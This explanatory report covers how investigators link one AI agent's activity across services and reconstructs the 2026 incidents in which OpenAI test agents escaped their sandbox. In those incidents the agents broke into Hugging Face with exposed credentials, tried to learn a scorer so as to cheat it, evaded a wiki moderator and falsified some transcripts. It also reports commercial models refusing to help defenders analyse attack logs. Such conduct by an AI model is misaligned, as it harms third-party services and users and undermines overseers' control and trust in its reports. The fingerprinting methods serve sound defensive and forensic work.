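# Linking one AI agent's activity across independent online services during an incident

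## What it means to link one agent across services, and what each party can see

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to act on other systems without a person approving each action. Many of those systems are online services, such as code hosts, wikis and cloud providers, and each service keeps its own records. Linking an agent's activity across services means judging that entries in two or more services' records came from the same agent. Security teams have long done this for human intruders. They need to do it more often for agents, because one agent can use several services in an afternoon, and the harm may only become apparent when someone combines the records.

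Suppose an agent opens an account on a code host, a site where developers store and share software, and creates an empty project. Ten minutes later it uploads a short script to a paste site, where anyone can leave text for others to fetch. Then it posts on a forum for people who run servers at home, recommending the script as a fix for a common fault. The code host sees one of the day's thousands of empty projects, the paste site sees a script from an anonymous visitor, and the forum sees a polite newcomer sharing a link. None of the three has reason for alarm. Someone with all three records would notice that a user with no history had, within half an hour, set up a way to get unknown code onto other people's machines, and would want to inspect the script.

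### Five meanings of "the same agent"

If the forum's moderator now asks the code host whether the same agent is behind both accounts, the moderator could mean at least five different things, and the right answer can depend on which one.

In the narrowest sense, "one agent" means one session, a single continuous run. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines a close equivalent, an "instance", as a context window (the text a model can process at one time) together with the user who started it. A single chat session is roughly one instance, and regenerating a reply creates another. This short definition leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for agents because one that saves notes to a file and starts afresh an hour later is a new instance with the old one's plans.

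A campaign is a set of sessions that share resources or a goal, whether or not they are the same running agent. If one session opened the account on the code host and a second wrote the forum post using notes from the first, the records belong to one campaign and two sessions. In a more extreme example from Chan and colleagues, an instance told to run an influence campaign creates many descendants, one for each target. A campaign is often the first thing an analyst can assert. *Defining Campaigns vs Threat Actors*, from the STIX Project's older documentation for a standard machine-readable format for describing attacks, recommends defining the campaign first, with a placeholder for the actor's identity. In a worked example for the current version of the format, the standards body OASIS describes two campaigns that targeted one political party's website a month apart, using different methods.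 It ties each campaign to the same actor through a separate "attributed-to" relationship, so an analyst can withdraw one attribution without changing the rest.

Two sessions may also run the same agent product (the software around a model) or the same underlying model. These are different, because one product can switch between models and rival products can use the same model. Neither match is strong evidence of who is responsible. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, configured one model to imitate five state-linked hacking groups and ran it 20 times on two practice networks. All 20 runs opened with the same techniques, whichever group the model was imitating. Differences appeared only later, in the runs that got far. The runs also shared a toolset, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from the model's, and the "groups" were only sets of instructions.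 Still, the results give good reason to expect that sessions run by two strangers with the same model and tools will look alike at the start.

The last reading is that the activity has the same operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys the agent, whether or not they intend what it does. One operator may run several agents on different models for unrelated purposes. Activity in a shared session normally has a shared operator, but finding a shared operator doesn't show that the session was shared. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper, draws a similar distinction for cyber operations that states run with AI. It separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and doesn't treat a finding on one as a finding on the others.

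A link is a judgement that activity on two services came from the same agent, campaign or operator, and it is of little use unless it specifies which of the three. A link is false if the activities had different sources. Even a correct link may not identify anyone. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay on human intruders, Lin compares typing rhythms to fingerprints. They can show that the same person carried out two intrusions, but they can't identify that person without a database to check them against.

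### Which answer each response needs

How much a service has to establish depends on what it wants to do. Lin matches three kinds of attribution to three purposes. An administrator whose files are disappearing needs to identify the machine responsible, but not its owner. A prosecutor needs to identify the person at the keyboard. Anyone who hopes to deter the next attack needs to identify the party behind that person, because that party can always recruit someone else. The kinds of attribution are somewhat different for agents.

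| Response | What someone must establish | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | The harmful traffic comes from that address | The service |
| Suspend an account on the service | Sessions under that account did the harm | The service |
| Warn other services what to look for | The sessions belong to one campaign | Any service involved |
| Cut off the agent's access to its model | Which session and which paying account made the model calls | The model provider |
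| Take legal action | Who the operator is | Victims or authorities, through legal process |

A match on product or model supports none of these by itself, though an investigator can use it to work out which provider to approach. Lin adds that more serious actions require more confidence. Milder responses can also go wrong. Some internet providers put many customers behind a single address, so blocking that address can shut out bystanders. An intruder with access to other machines can also return from one of them.

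### Who sees what

The service sees actions, the accounts that took them and the network traffic that carried them, all of which can mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cautions that a network address may not reliably identify an agent instance, and that each access token (a digital key software uses to log in) belongs to only one service. Borrowed logins are a worse problem because, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out, an agent that uses a person's credential looks exactly like that person in every downstream log.

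The model provider is the company that runs the model and logs each call to it under an account. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume a log that holds the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each call. The provider does not see the agent's tools, the machine the agent runs on or anything the operator's software did to a text before passing it to the model. The provider's log may well contain a command that the model wrote for the code host, but the provider has no independent record of what that command did there.

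An operator who logs carefully can have records of both the agent's model calls and its actions, but one who leaves an agent running unattended may have neither and may first learn of the forum post from a complaint.

Chocron and colleagues call the split between the first two parties the observability gap. The "vendor" is the model provider, and the "authority" is whoever investigates for the victims, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The authority can watch the agent and interact with it, but cannot see the model calls or the account behind them. The vendor can see both but not the outside events that caused the calls, so neither party can link the agent to an account from its own observations. Identifying the model does not close the gap, because many accounts share one model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from a company that hosts AI models and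 datasets, shows the gap from the authority's side. It describes many thousands of actions by an agent across short-lived sandboxes (disposable computing environments), with the model behind them still unknown. To close the gap, Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive content for the agent to read and asking the vendor to search its logs for that content, which requires both sides to take part.

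Their definition leaves out a second gap, between the code host, the paste site and the forum. Chan and colleagues observe that access tokens do not identify an entity across services, and that user accounts only separate one user's systems from another's. Lin noticed the same problem with human intruders, where one victim may hold part of the evidence and a second victim the rest. This gap matters most when the operator runs the model on its own hardware. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents because no vendor has a log to search. Most of the available evidence is then in the services' own records.

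Verifiable identifiers would make much of this easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for them so that others can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for identifiers that distinguish individual instances of the same agent. But identifiers can be stolen, and an operator with something to hide has reason not to issue one, so a service has to be able to work from traces during an incident.

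### What agents change, and what they do not

Chocron and colleagues accept that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use the same accounts and networks and leave the same sorts of metadata. For a single incident, existing methods are enough. Investigators combine platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal process until they reach the operator. Chocron and colleagues question whether people can keep doing this case by case, and point to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. This example from another field shows how a working manual process can fail when volume rises, but it doesn't measure how many agent incidents there are.

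The most obvious difference is speed, since an agent can finish using a service before anyone there has opened the first alert. One operator can also run many agents at once, and one task can start several sessions, so the traces are spread across accounts with no visible connection. The machines running the agents may exist for only minutes. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) warns that tying an agent's identity to an address, a device or a model instance makes that identity depend on temporary conditions. A service's logs tend to record these same details.

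Attribution for agents should also cover harm that no operator intended. Lin treats attribution as a question that arises once investigators suspect foul play, and mostly sets accidents aside. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's systems with requests, and a customer-retention agent that finds guilt-laden messages effective and escalates into harassment. The company flooded with requests needs to reach the operator as urgently as if they were a deliberate attack, and the operator may be grateful to hear about the problem.

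Some familiar clues also become less useful. Lin mentions activity that matches one country's working hours, which is weak evidence when software can run all night. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting agents that have escaped human control, notes that an agent has no ideology or associates to trace. It does have a lineage: the laboratory that built the model, the training that shaped it and the deployment that started it. This lineage becomes harder to establish as the agent acquires its own infrastructure, which is a good reason to start linking its activity early.

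### Whether a person directed it

A correct link does not show whether anyone told the agent to do what it did. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) examines this question on Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent and outsiders cannot see the instructions behind it. The paper concludes that an observer cannot tell from a single post whether a person directed it, even with the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies. For any post that an agent wrote of its own accord, an operator could have produced the same visible result by privately instructing the agent to write on that topic, in that community's style, at about that time.

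Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a conjecture, and their data (370,737 posts from 46,872 agents over 12 days) do not test it, because no outside observer knows which posts a person ordered. The construction rules out proof from a single post, but one history could still be far more probable than the other.

They allow for exceptions, such as when an agent responds to an unforeseen event faster than a person could compose and send an instruction. The response was then more likely the agent's own, although a standing order to comment on all news of a certain kind would produce the same speed. A slow response does not establish whether a person directed it. Large groups of agents can also differ measurably. Accounts with strong outside validation, such as a verified email address and a linked owner, took part in 2.31 communities on average, against 1.15 for weakly validated ones, but that comparison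 does not separate agents directed by people from those acting on their own. The private information that agents reveal is of more immediate use to an investigator. By a rough count based on text patterns, 26.8% of the posts gave away details such as credentials, locations or the operator's identity.

A service can link two posts to the same agent without knowing whether a person ordered either one, but it should not infer the operator's intentions from the posts. Its first message to a suspected operator should allow that the operator may not know what the agent is doing.

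### The order of work

An indicator is a searchable trace of an incident, such as an address, an account name, a stolen credential or a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents). A fingerprint is a set of technical or behavioural features that distinguishes one kind of client or agent from others. In the invented case, the link to the paste site is an indicator, and how the agent's software makes web requests could form part of a fingerprint. Threat intelligence is information that organisations exchange about attacks so that others can detect or stop them. NIST (2017) lists better detection of campaigns as one benefit of sharing it.

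Each service first records what the agent did and extracts a fingerprint. It then describes the activity in a form that others can search for and chooses whom to tell, within the limits of privacy and antitrust law. Services with something to look for compare their records, if possible without handing them over, and consider whether a match means one session, one campaign or a coincidence. Asking the model provider to trace the session and its account is usually the last step, but sometimes it has to happen sooner. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep their logs for a limited time, so a service that already suspects a particular provider would do well to ask it on the first day to preserve them.

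## How the Hugging Face and wiki incidents of 2026 were pieced together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In May and June, other OpenAI agents had filled a disused German wiki with messages to one another. In both cases, the record was spread across several services. OpenAI and Hugging Face combined their records a week after the intrusion ended, by comparing credentials, a hostname (the network name of a server) and an account name. The wiki connection only became public in September, and the people who made it worked for neither the wiki nor OpenAI.

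### Where the July intrusion left traces

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models find and exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host material about the test and targeted it.

Hugging Face, the victim, published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reports that it recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions span four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents took 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July, more than five a minute, and 3,892 on Sunday, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes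 the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Those two days account for two-thirds of the recorded activity.

The agents worked mostly through other people's services. They ran commands from a container (an isolated computing environment) that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had set up. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI also describes an account on a storage platform it calls Organization 1. The account belonged to an ordinary user, but its login details were already public, and from 9 to 13 July the agents used it to store credentials and files. They moved data through paste sites and a request-capture service, which records whatever a program sends to it. noze reports more than a hundred single-use addresses on that service alone. The agents also left commands and results in public datasets on Hugging Face itself.

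None of the services in between had much evidence of the break-in. Modal saw a customer's container running commands, and it has since confirmed that nobody compromised its platform. Organization 1 saw a user storing files. The paste and capture services received brief, ordinary visits, and traffic to such sites rarely sets off an alarm because they have good reputations. Hugging Face could see the damage but not who was responsible. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning and commands, but for ten days it didn't connect them with a break-in at another company.

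### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Before anyone could link records between companies, Hugging Face had to link them between its own systems. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it detected the compromise by correlating security alerts in a pipeline that uses language models to sort them. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools produced alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them the right priority or combined them while it was going on. These accounts can both be true if the correlation came late. One of the company's repairs, which ensures that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, suggests that it did. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face on the difficulty of correlating thousands of faint signals across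 several systems while the agent kept trying new routes.

The reconstruction depended on luck. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff managed to retrieve some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's container. Investigators matched the commands in those logs to the effects recorded by Hugging Face's own API and dataset-processing machines. The victim therefore made the first cross-service link in this case alone, using another party's records. Most victims will not get access to the machine an attack was run from, and without it Hugging Face would have had a long list of effects and much less idea of what produced them.

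The log held 17,600 actions, too many to read by hand in the time available, so Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of events, extract indicators of compromise, list the credentials that the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the days that its usual methods would have taken. It first tried commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked the requests because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker submits it. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

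The model helped most by decoding what the agents had sent, much of which they had split, compressed and encrypted. A plain-text search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. Another service that is warned about a stolen credential and finds no plain-text match in its logs may therefore still have handled that credential.

### From disclosure to match, 16 to 20 July

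Hugging Face announced the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. It did not know which model the agents used, and considered both a hosted model whose safeguards had been defeated and an open-weight model. The company had extracted indicators by then, but its announcement included no address, account name, hostname or other indicator that a reader could search for.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected any OpenAI data. The two companies were therefore talking three days before they discovered that each held half of the record. OpenAI's question gave neither side a reason to compare hostnames, and it is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face had yet noticed OpenAI hostnames among its findings.

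On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity around Artifactory, a store of software packages that the company ran for its research agents. OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face at the time. The agents that set off the alert were acting against OpenAI's own systems, and their actions did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. But the alert led staff to review earlier test runs. One run had involved a file stored publicly with Organization 1, and by analysing it, staff identified a single account there as the agents' outside storage area. They preserved the account's contents.

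The preserved files on 20 July included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate them (replace them so that the old ones stop working). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had turned up OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) picks out this exchange, from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

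The three overlaps differ in strength. OpenAI concluded only that the two companies were possibly looking at the same incident when it considered the credentials. One of its agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, and if the two rotated ones came from there, an unrelated thief could have had them too. The Organization 1 account is better evidence of one campaign, because both investigations had independently identified it as a place where the intruders kept their material. Its login details were also public, though, so it is not proof. The hostname points to a particular company's systems, but an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there would have left the same hostname. Only OpenAI could rule this out, using its records of what its agents had done.

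The match came 11 days after the first recovered action and about seven days after the last. It came four days after Hugging Face's announcement, three after OpenAI's first enquiry and one after the internal alert. The work went quickly once OpenAI was looking. Most of the delay came earlier, some of it before the intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

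If Hugging Face already had the hostname, publishing it in the announcement of 16 July might have saved several days, because OpenAI would have recognised the name of its own server. There are decent reasons for leaving such details out, especially while credentials still work and an investigation is open. Even the replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* has its hostnames and indicators removed or made generic. The company could have sent the details privately to the customers who wrote to it, but most companies don't think of worried customers as possible sources of an attack as well as possible victims.

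### How many agents there were

Hugging Face's summary referred to a single "agent", but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of an unauthorised message board the agents had set up among themselves. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack.

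OpenAI had meant to keep these runs separate, but the agents found one another, assigned tasks and developed rules for avoiding conflicts. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. It had taken over from the agent that started the board, and both were working on the same test problem. OpenAI says the runs used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the work.

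Whether "the same agent" was behind everything in Hugging Face's logs depends on what "agent" means, because the activity came from multiple sessions and more than one model, but from a single campaign and operator. A request to stop "the agent" that identified one session would have left about 699 others running. An analyst who went by operator alone would have made the opposite mistake and merged the July intrusion with an earlier event. On 26 May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated piece of research had used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the intrusion.

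Access to the agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of why they acted as they did. Hugging Face had inferred from the agent's actions that it wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face was right that the agent was trying to cheat but wrong about the method, and one can't expect to infer much more than that from actions alone.

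The count has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues warn that their data missed a small part of the communication, and that the volume forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained passages that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. This falsification gives a service some reason to insist on its own log when it disagrees with the operator's about what an agent did, even though the operator's log is closer to the agent.

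### The German wiki

The agents on the wiki had the harmless task of answering a series of timed questions by searching the web. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to it. They settled on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, traces the activity from a test edit on another public wiki on 11 May. The first successful post to DSE wiki followed on 24 May. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleared them away as spam. That was a sensible reading of what the moderator had, which was some lists of links on a dead site. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following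 week. By 19 June an agent had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and had made a backup whose name began with ZZZ, so that it would go last.

The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts in total. They could also read the deleted pages, because the wiki keeps a history of every edit longer than 64 characters, though shorter edits are lost. If the moderator's deletions had been permanent, the main evidence would have disappeared before anyone recognized what it was.

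Von Arx and colleagues published on 4 September. They had three main grounds for naming OpenAI:

- The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's in their posts. Taken alone this is weak, since anyone can type a company's name, and these same agents impersonated the wiki's moderators.
- Nearly all the edits came from one cloud. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives the share as about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits, from Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI often uses. So do a great many other companies.
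- Addresses that the researchers tie to OpenAI began visiting the wiki on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped. On 26 June there were 33 of them.

The visits are the most telling of these, and they are known only because the wiki, unlike most sites, publishes its visitors' network addresses. collusion.wiki interprets the sequence as a sign that OpenAI found the message board and shut the activity down. The activity would also have stopped if the run had happened to finish that day, but that would not explain why people connected with OpenAI had started reading an abandoned German wiki.

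Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged the German wiki by 10 September, which settles who the operator was for that site. Accounts still differ on when the company knew. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from the visitor addresses and other evidence that it knew before the Hugging Face attack. A Reuters report quoted by Willison cites two people familiar with the matter who said that officials learned of it "weeks ago", which would more naturally mean August than June. Both could be right if the staff who visited in June did not tell their superiors. The METR and Redwood investigators could not find out, because the period that OpenAI set for them began on 26 June, four days after the main activity ended.

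### One operator, probably two campaigns

In both incidents, agents turned a service into a message board and shared ways to cheat on a test (Fortune, 2026). Von Arx and colleagues nevertheless judge that the incidents probably involved different groups of agents. The wiki agents had permission to use the web for their task, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not.

Agents in both incidents used strings of Zs as prefixes. The wiki agents put ZZZ in front of page names in June to outlast the moderator. In July, agents on the internal message board began messages with "zz", and the first command on the Modal customer's container printed a marker beginning with ZZ. Mowshowitz thinks the prefix came from the wiki. If so, the July agents might have read the wiki, or training might have fixed the habit in the model. OpenAI reports that the July agents' model was in training while an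 earlier internal message board was running, which makes the training explanation plausible. Alternatively, models of one family may simply tend to mark things with a string that sorts last and is easy to search for.

Under any of these explanations, the prefix is fair evidence that the agents share a lineage but does little to show that they were part of the same campaign. An investigator who had only the two sets of text and treated the prefix as a signature could easily have reported that a single group of agents had moved from the wiki to Hugging Face.

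Names are also an unreliable way to count sessions. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct names on DSE wiki over six weeks. The agents chose their own names. One agent could use several names and two could pick the same one, so the number of sessions might be well above or below 3,700.

### How the search spread to other sites

After the Hugging Face attack, Von Arx and colleagues wondered whether other agents had left traces on the open web. They had no tip from OpenAI and no indicator to search for, so they started from what such an agent could do. According to Willison's account of the appendix to their report, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of software would let a client with read access leave text behind. Its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They then asked for well-known examples of each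 category in turn, and the software involved in the wiki incident came up second among the wikis.

This approach suits an investigator who knows roughly what agents can do but nothing about a particular incident. Its drawback is the long list of places to look. It was practical here because wikis are public and keep their history, but it would have found nothing on a service whose records only its own staff can read.

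Von Arx and colleagues put their whole dataset online, with personal information removed, and Willison turned it into a searchable database the same day. This made further searches much easier, because anyone could now take an odd name or a repeated phrase from the posts and look for it elsewhere. Within a week the researchers had added ten more websites to their report. Members of Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord, had by their own count traced likely agent activity to at least 14, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents*, by the security company Zenity Labs, describes about 1,000 further messages that the company found on four more services by searching public sources. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the original researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the new finds point to activity before and after the period covered in the first report.

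These later links are weaker than the first. Axios notes that most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, that much of the material lacks independent confirmation, and that volunteers have not traced most of the new sites to any company. A reader can often see that agents wrote the posts, and sometimes that the posts resemble those on the German wiki, but cannot tell who ran the agents. Now that the names and phrases are public, a prankster, or another agent that has read the coverage, can copy them. A post is therefore stronger evidence if the site's own history dates it to before 4 September.

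The Hugging Face intrusion also left a public trail. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by a group of outside investigators on 25 September, reconstructs part of the attack from public information and describes many previously unreported behaviours. Ten weeks after the agents stopped, and after both companies had published long technical accounts, services that anyone could visit still held unreported evidence.

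The delays in the wiki column below run to the publication of the researchers' report. They had found the posts somewhat earlier.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, by 13 July | A moderator, on 2 June, who took the posts for spam |
| Who made the link to OpenAI | OpenAI and Hugging Face together, on 20 July | Outside researchers, on 4 September |
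| Evidence that made it | Two credentials already rotated, OpenAI's Artifactory hostname, the same Organization 1 account | Agents naming OpenAI, edits from Microsoft Azure, visits from addresses tied to OpenAI |
| From first activity to link | 11 days | 103 days |
| From first notice to link | 7 days | 94 days |
| From end of main activity to link | 7 days | 74 days |

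## Recording and fingerprinting an agent on one service

Investigators could link the incidents of 2026 only because some service had the right records. The German wiki had them largely by luck, since it publishes its visitors' addresses and keeps most old edits. A service that wants to compare its records with others' has to decide what to keep before an incident starts. It can use those records to derive a fingerprint, which usually identifies the agent product or the model. Many customers use the same product, so the service also needs the names, accounts and texts that belong to a single session.

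### What to record

An ordinary web server log records the time, the visitor's address, the page and the User-Agent, a line of text the client sends to identify its software. This is enough to count visits, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes one automated client from another. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded much more on a test site, and their list of fields is a sensible starting point. The table below adds the account and content records that a code host or a wiki would need. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, opens each connection with an exchange called a handshake.

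| What to record | What it is for | How services lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each request, from a synchronised clock | Putting events on two services in order | A clock that is minutes off can reverse the order |
| Account, session and access-token identifiers | Tying actions to one login when the address changes | Deleting a spam account may delete its history |
| Source address and port | Searching other services' logs | The server overwrites old logs |
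| All request headers, in the order they arrived | Identifying the client's software | Ordinary logs keep one or two headers |
| TLS handshake features | Identifying the client's network software | They vanish with the connection unless the server saves them |
| Order of requests, including failed ones | Seeing how the agent went about its task | Some services log only a sample, or only successes |
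| Content posted, with edits and deletions | Finding names, phrases and links to search for | Moderators clear it away |
| Content read, in the version served | Knowing what the agent could have learned, and from where | Pages change and nobody keeps the old version |

Each service sets its own retention periods, but records usually disappear in the same order. Many services never save handshake features. A service behind a protective proxy doesn't receive the visitor's handshake and has to get those features from the company that runs the proxy. Server logs with addresses and headers often last for days or weeks before the software overwrites them. Account records tend to last as long as the account, and posts last until somebody removes them.

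A small wiki may therefore have little record of an agent beyond its posts. Its administrator could still search for a phrase that another site reports, but could not tell whether two user names shared an address or ran the same software. The easiest remedy is to copy the logs and affected pages as soon as something looks odd, before cleaning up.

Kang and colleagues also saved a digest, or hash, of the body of each request, which lets two services check whether they received the same file without storing the file itself. Digests match only when the copies are exact. Changing one word of a message changes its digest, so the service should keep the text of posts.

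### From the handshake to the wording

When a client opens an encrypted connection, it first sends a ClientHello message, which lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference. JA3 condenses this list and some related settings into one short code. Chrome now shuffles part of the ClientHello, which would give a single browser many JA3 codes, so the newer JA4 sorts that part before computing its code. In Kang and colleagues' tests, two agents listed the encryption method AES first and four listed ChaCha20 first. The researchers suspect the difference comes from whether the machine has special hardware for AES, in which case the order would reflect the computer and not the agent. Many programs also share a code because they use the same network library.

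HTTP headers, the lines of information sent with each web request, are more revealing. Browsers attach headers that describe the kind of request. In 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, these headers formed combinations that no ordinary browser would produce. In 93% of requests from AutoGen, another open-source system, two headers indicated different browsers. Browser Use also sent its headers in 209 different orders across 210 page requests, and the other agents varied about as much, whereas a person's browser normally keeps to one order. Kang and colleagues attribute this variation to the agents' reasoning, but that is doubtful because the browser or automation software normally assembles headers without input from the model. A service should check whether the pattern appears on its own server before relying on it.

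A script on a web page can record mouse movements, scrolling and typing. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents about 1,000 times each on a test site and compared them with 56 students. The agents' pointers jumped to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the page. The agents also differed from one another in how they entered text. Manus left about 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes and Skyvern about 9.5. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, and Claude's browser extension normally filled in fields without any keystrokes.

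The gaps between actions can also identify the model inside the agent. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models the same search and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. All 14 used the same harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The most useful features were how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. A slow server could in principle produce such differences, so the researchers ran three of the models on two different serving programs. A classifier trained on one program still scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other. (These scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a classifier misses cases and when it mislabels them.)

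The last layer is what the agent decides to do and in what order. Four of the six agents that Kang and colleagues tested skipped the final exercise in all 30 of their runs, apparently because they plan their whole route before they start. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents, which can reach the same result through different sequences of edits, tests and repairs.

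An agent's wording can also help identify the model it runs on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up decoy services for AI agents to attack, and made the agents write text such as change records and rollback notes before they could get what they were after. From the text alone, a simple comparison of letter sequences picked the right model out of 15 in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing. When the decoys also required the agent to name its model, accuracy rose to 91% and 92%.

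The harness also leaves traces. Some harnesses shorten anything that looks like a password before the model reads it. If an agent tries to log in with a shortened password, the service's operator can narrow down which harness the agent uses. Using tests like this, Pasquini and colleagues picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

The layers a service can use depend on how the agent reaches it. Code hosts and paste sites often receive requests from command-line programs, which don't use a mouse or run scripts in pages. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues print in detail, every request came from curl, a very common program for fetching web addresses. The handshake and headers then identify only curl, which leaves the timing, commands and text as evidence about the agent. In an easy case, commands alone can be enough to identify the model family. *Trace*, a study Pasquini and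 colleagues describe, did this correctly in 98% of sessions using shell commands, but it covered only seven models and one scenario.

### "Whose Agent Are You?" in detail

Kang and colleagues tested the layers together on a single website they built for the purpose. It had seven pages covering five exercises, such as finding which of two identical buttons works, or uncovering a button that appears only when the pointer passes over a panel. They gave every agent the same instructions to visit the pages in a fixed order and do one thing on each.

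Three of the six agents were open source (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), and all three ran on GPT-5.4-mini so that any difference between them came from the software. The others were the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each running its maker's own model. Every agent made 30 runs. For comparison, 30 people did the same exercises, and three conventional web crawlers (Scrapy, Heritrix and Nutch) each crawled the site 30 times.

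The researchers extracted 188 features from each run and gave them to an Extra Trees classifier, which builds 200 randomised decision trees and combines their predictions. They trained it on 29 runs of each agent, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every run had been used for testing.

| Layer | Features | Accuracy | Mean F1 for the six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 9 | 85.7% | 0.84 |
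| TLS and connection settings | 36 | 76.7% | 0.58 |
| HTTP headers | 35 | 82.0% | 0.66 |
| Behaviour in the page | 108 | 100% | 1.00 |
| All together | 188 | 100% | 1.00 |

The last column averages the scores Kang and colleagues give for each agent. For the network layers, this average is lower than the accuracy because the accuracy includes the crawlers, which were very easy to recognise. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's agents looked nearly identical on the network, and the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from TLS or headers (F1 of zero on both). It told the three apart every time from their behaviour in the page.

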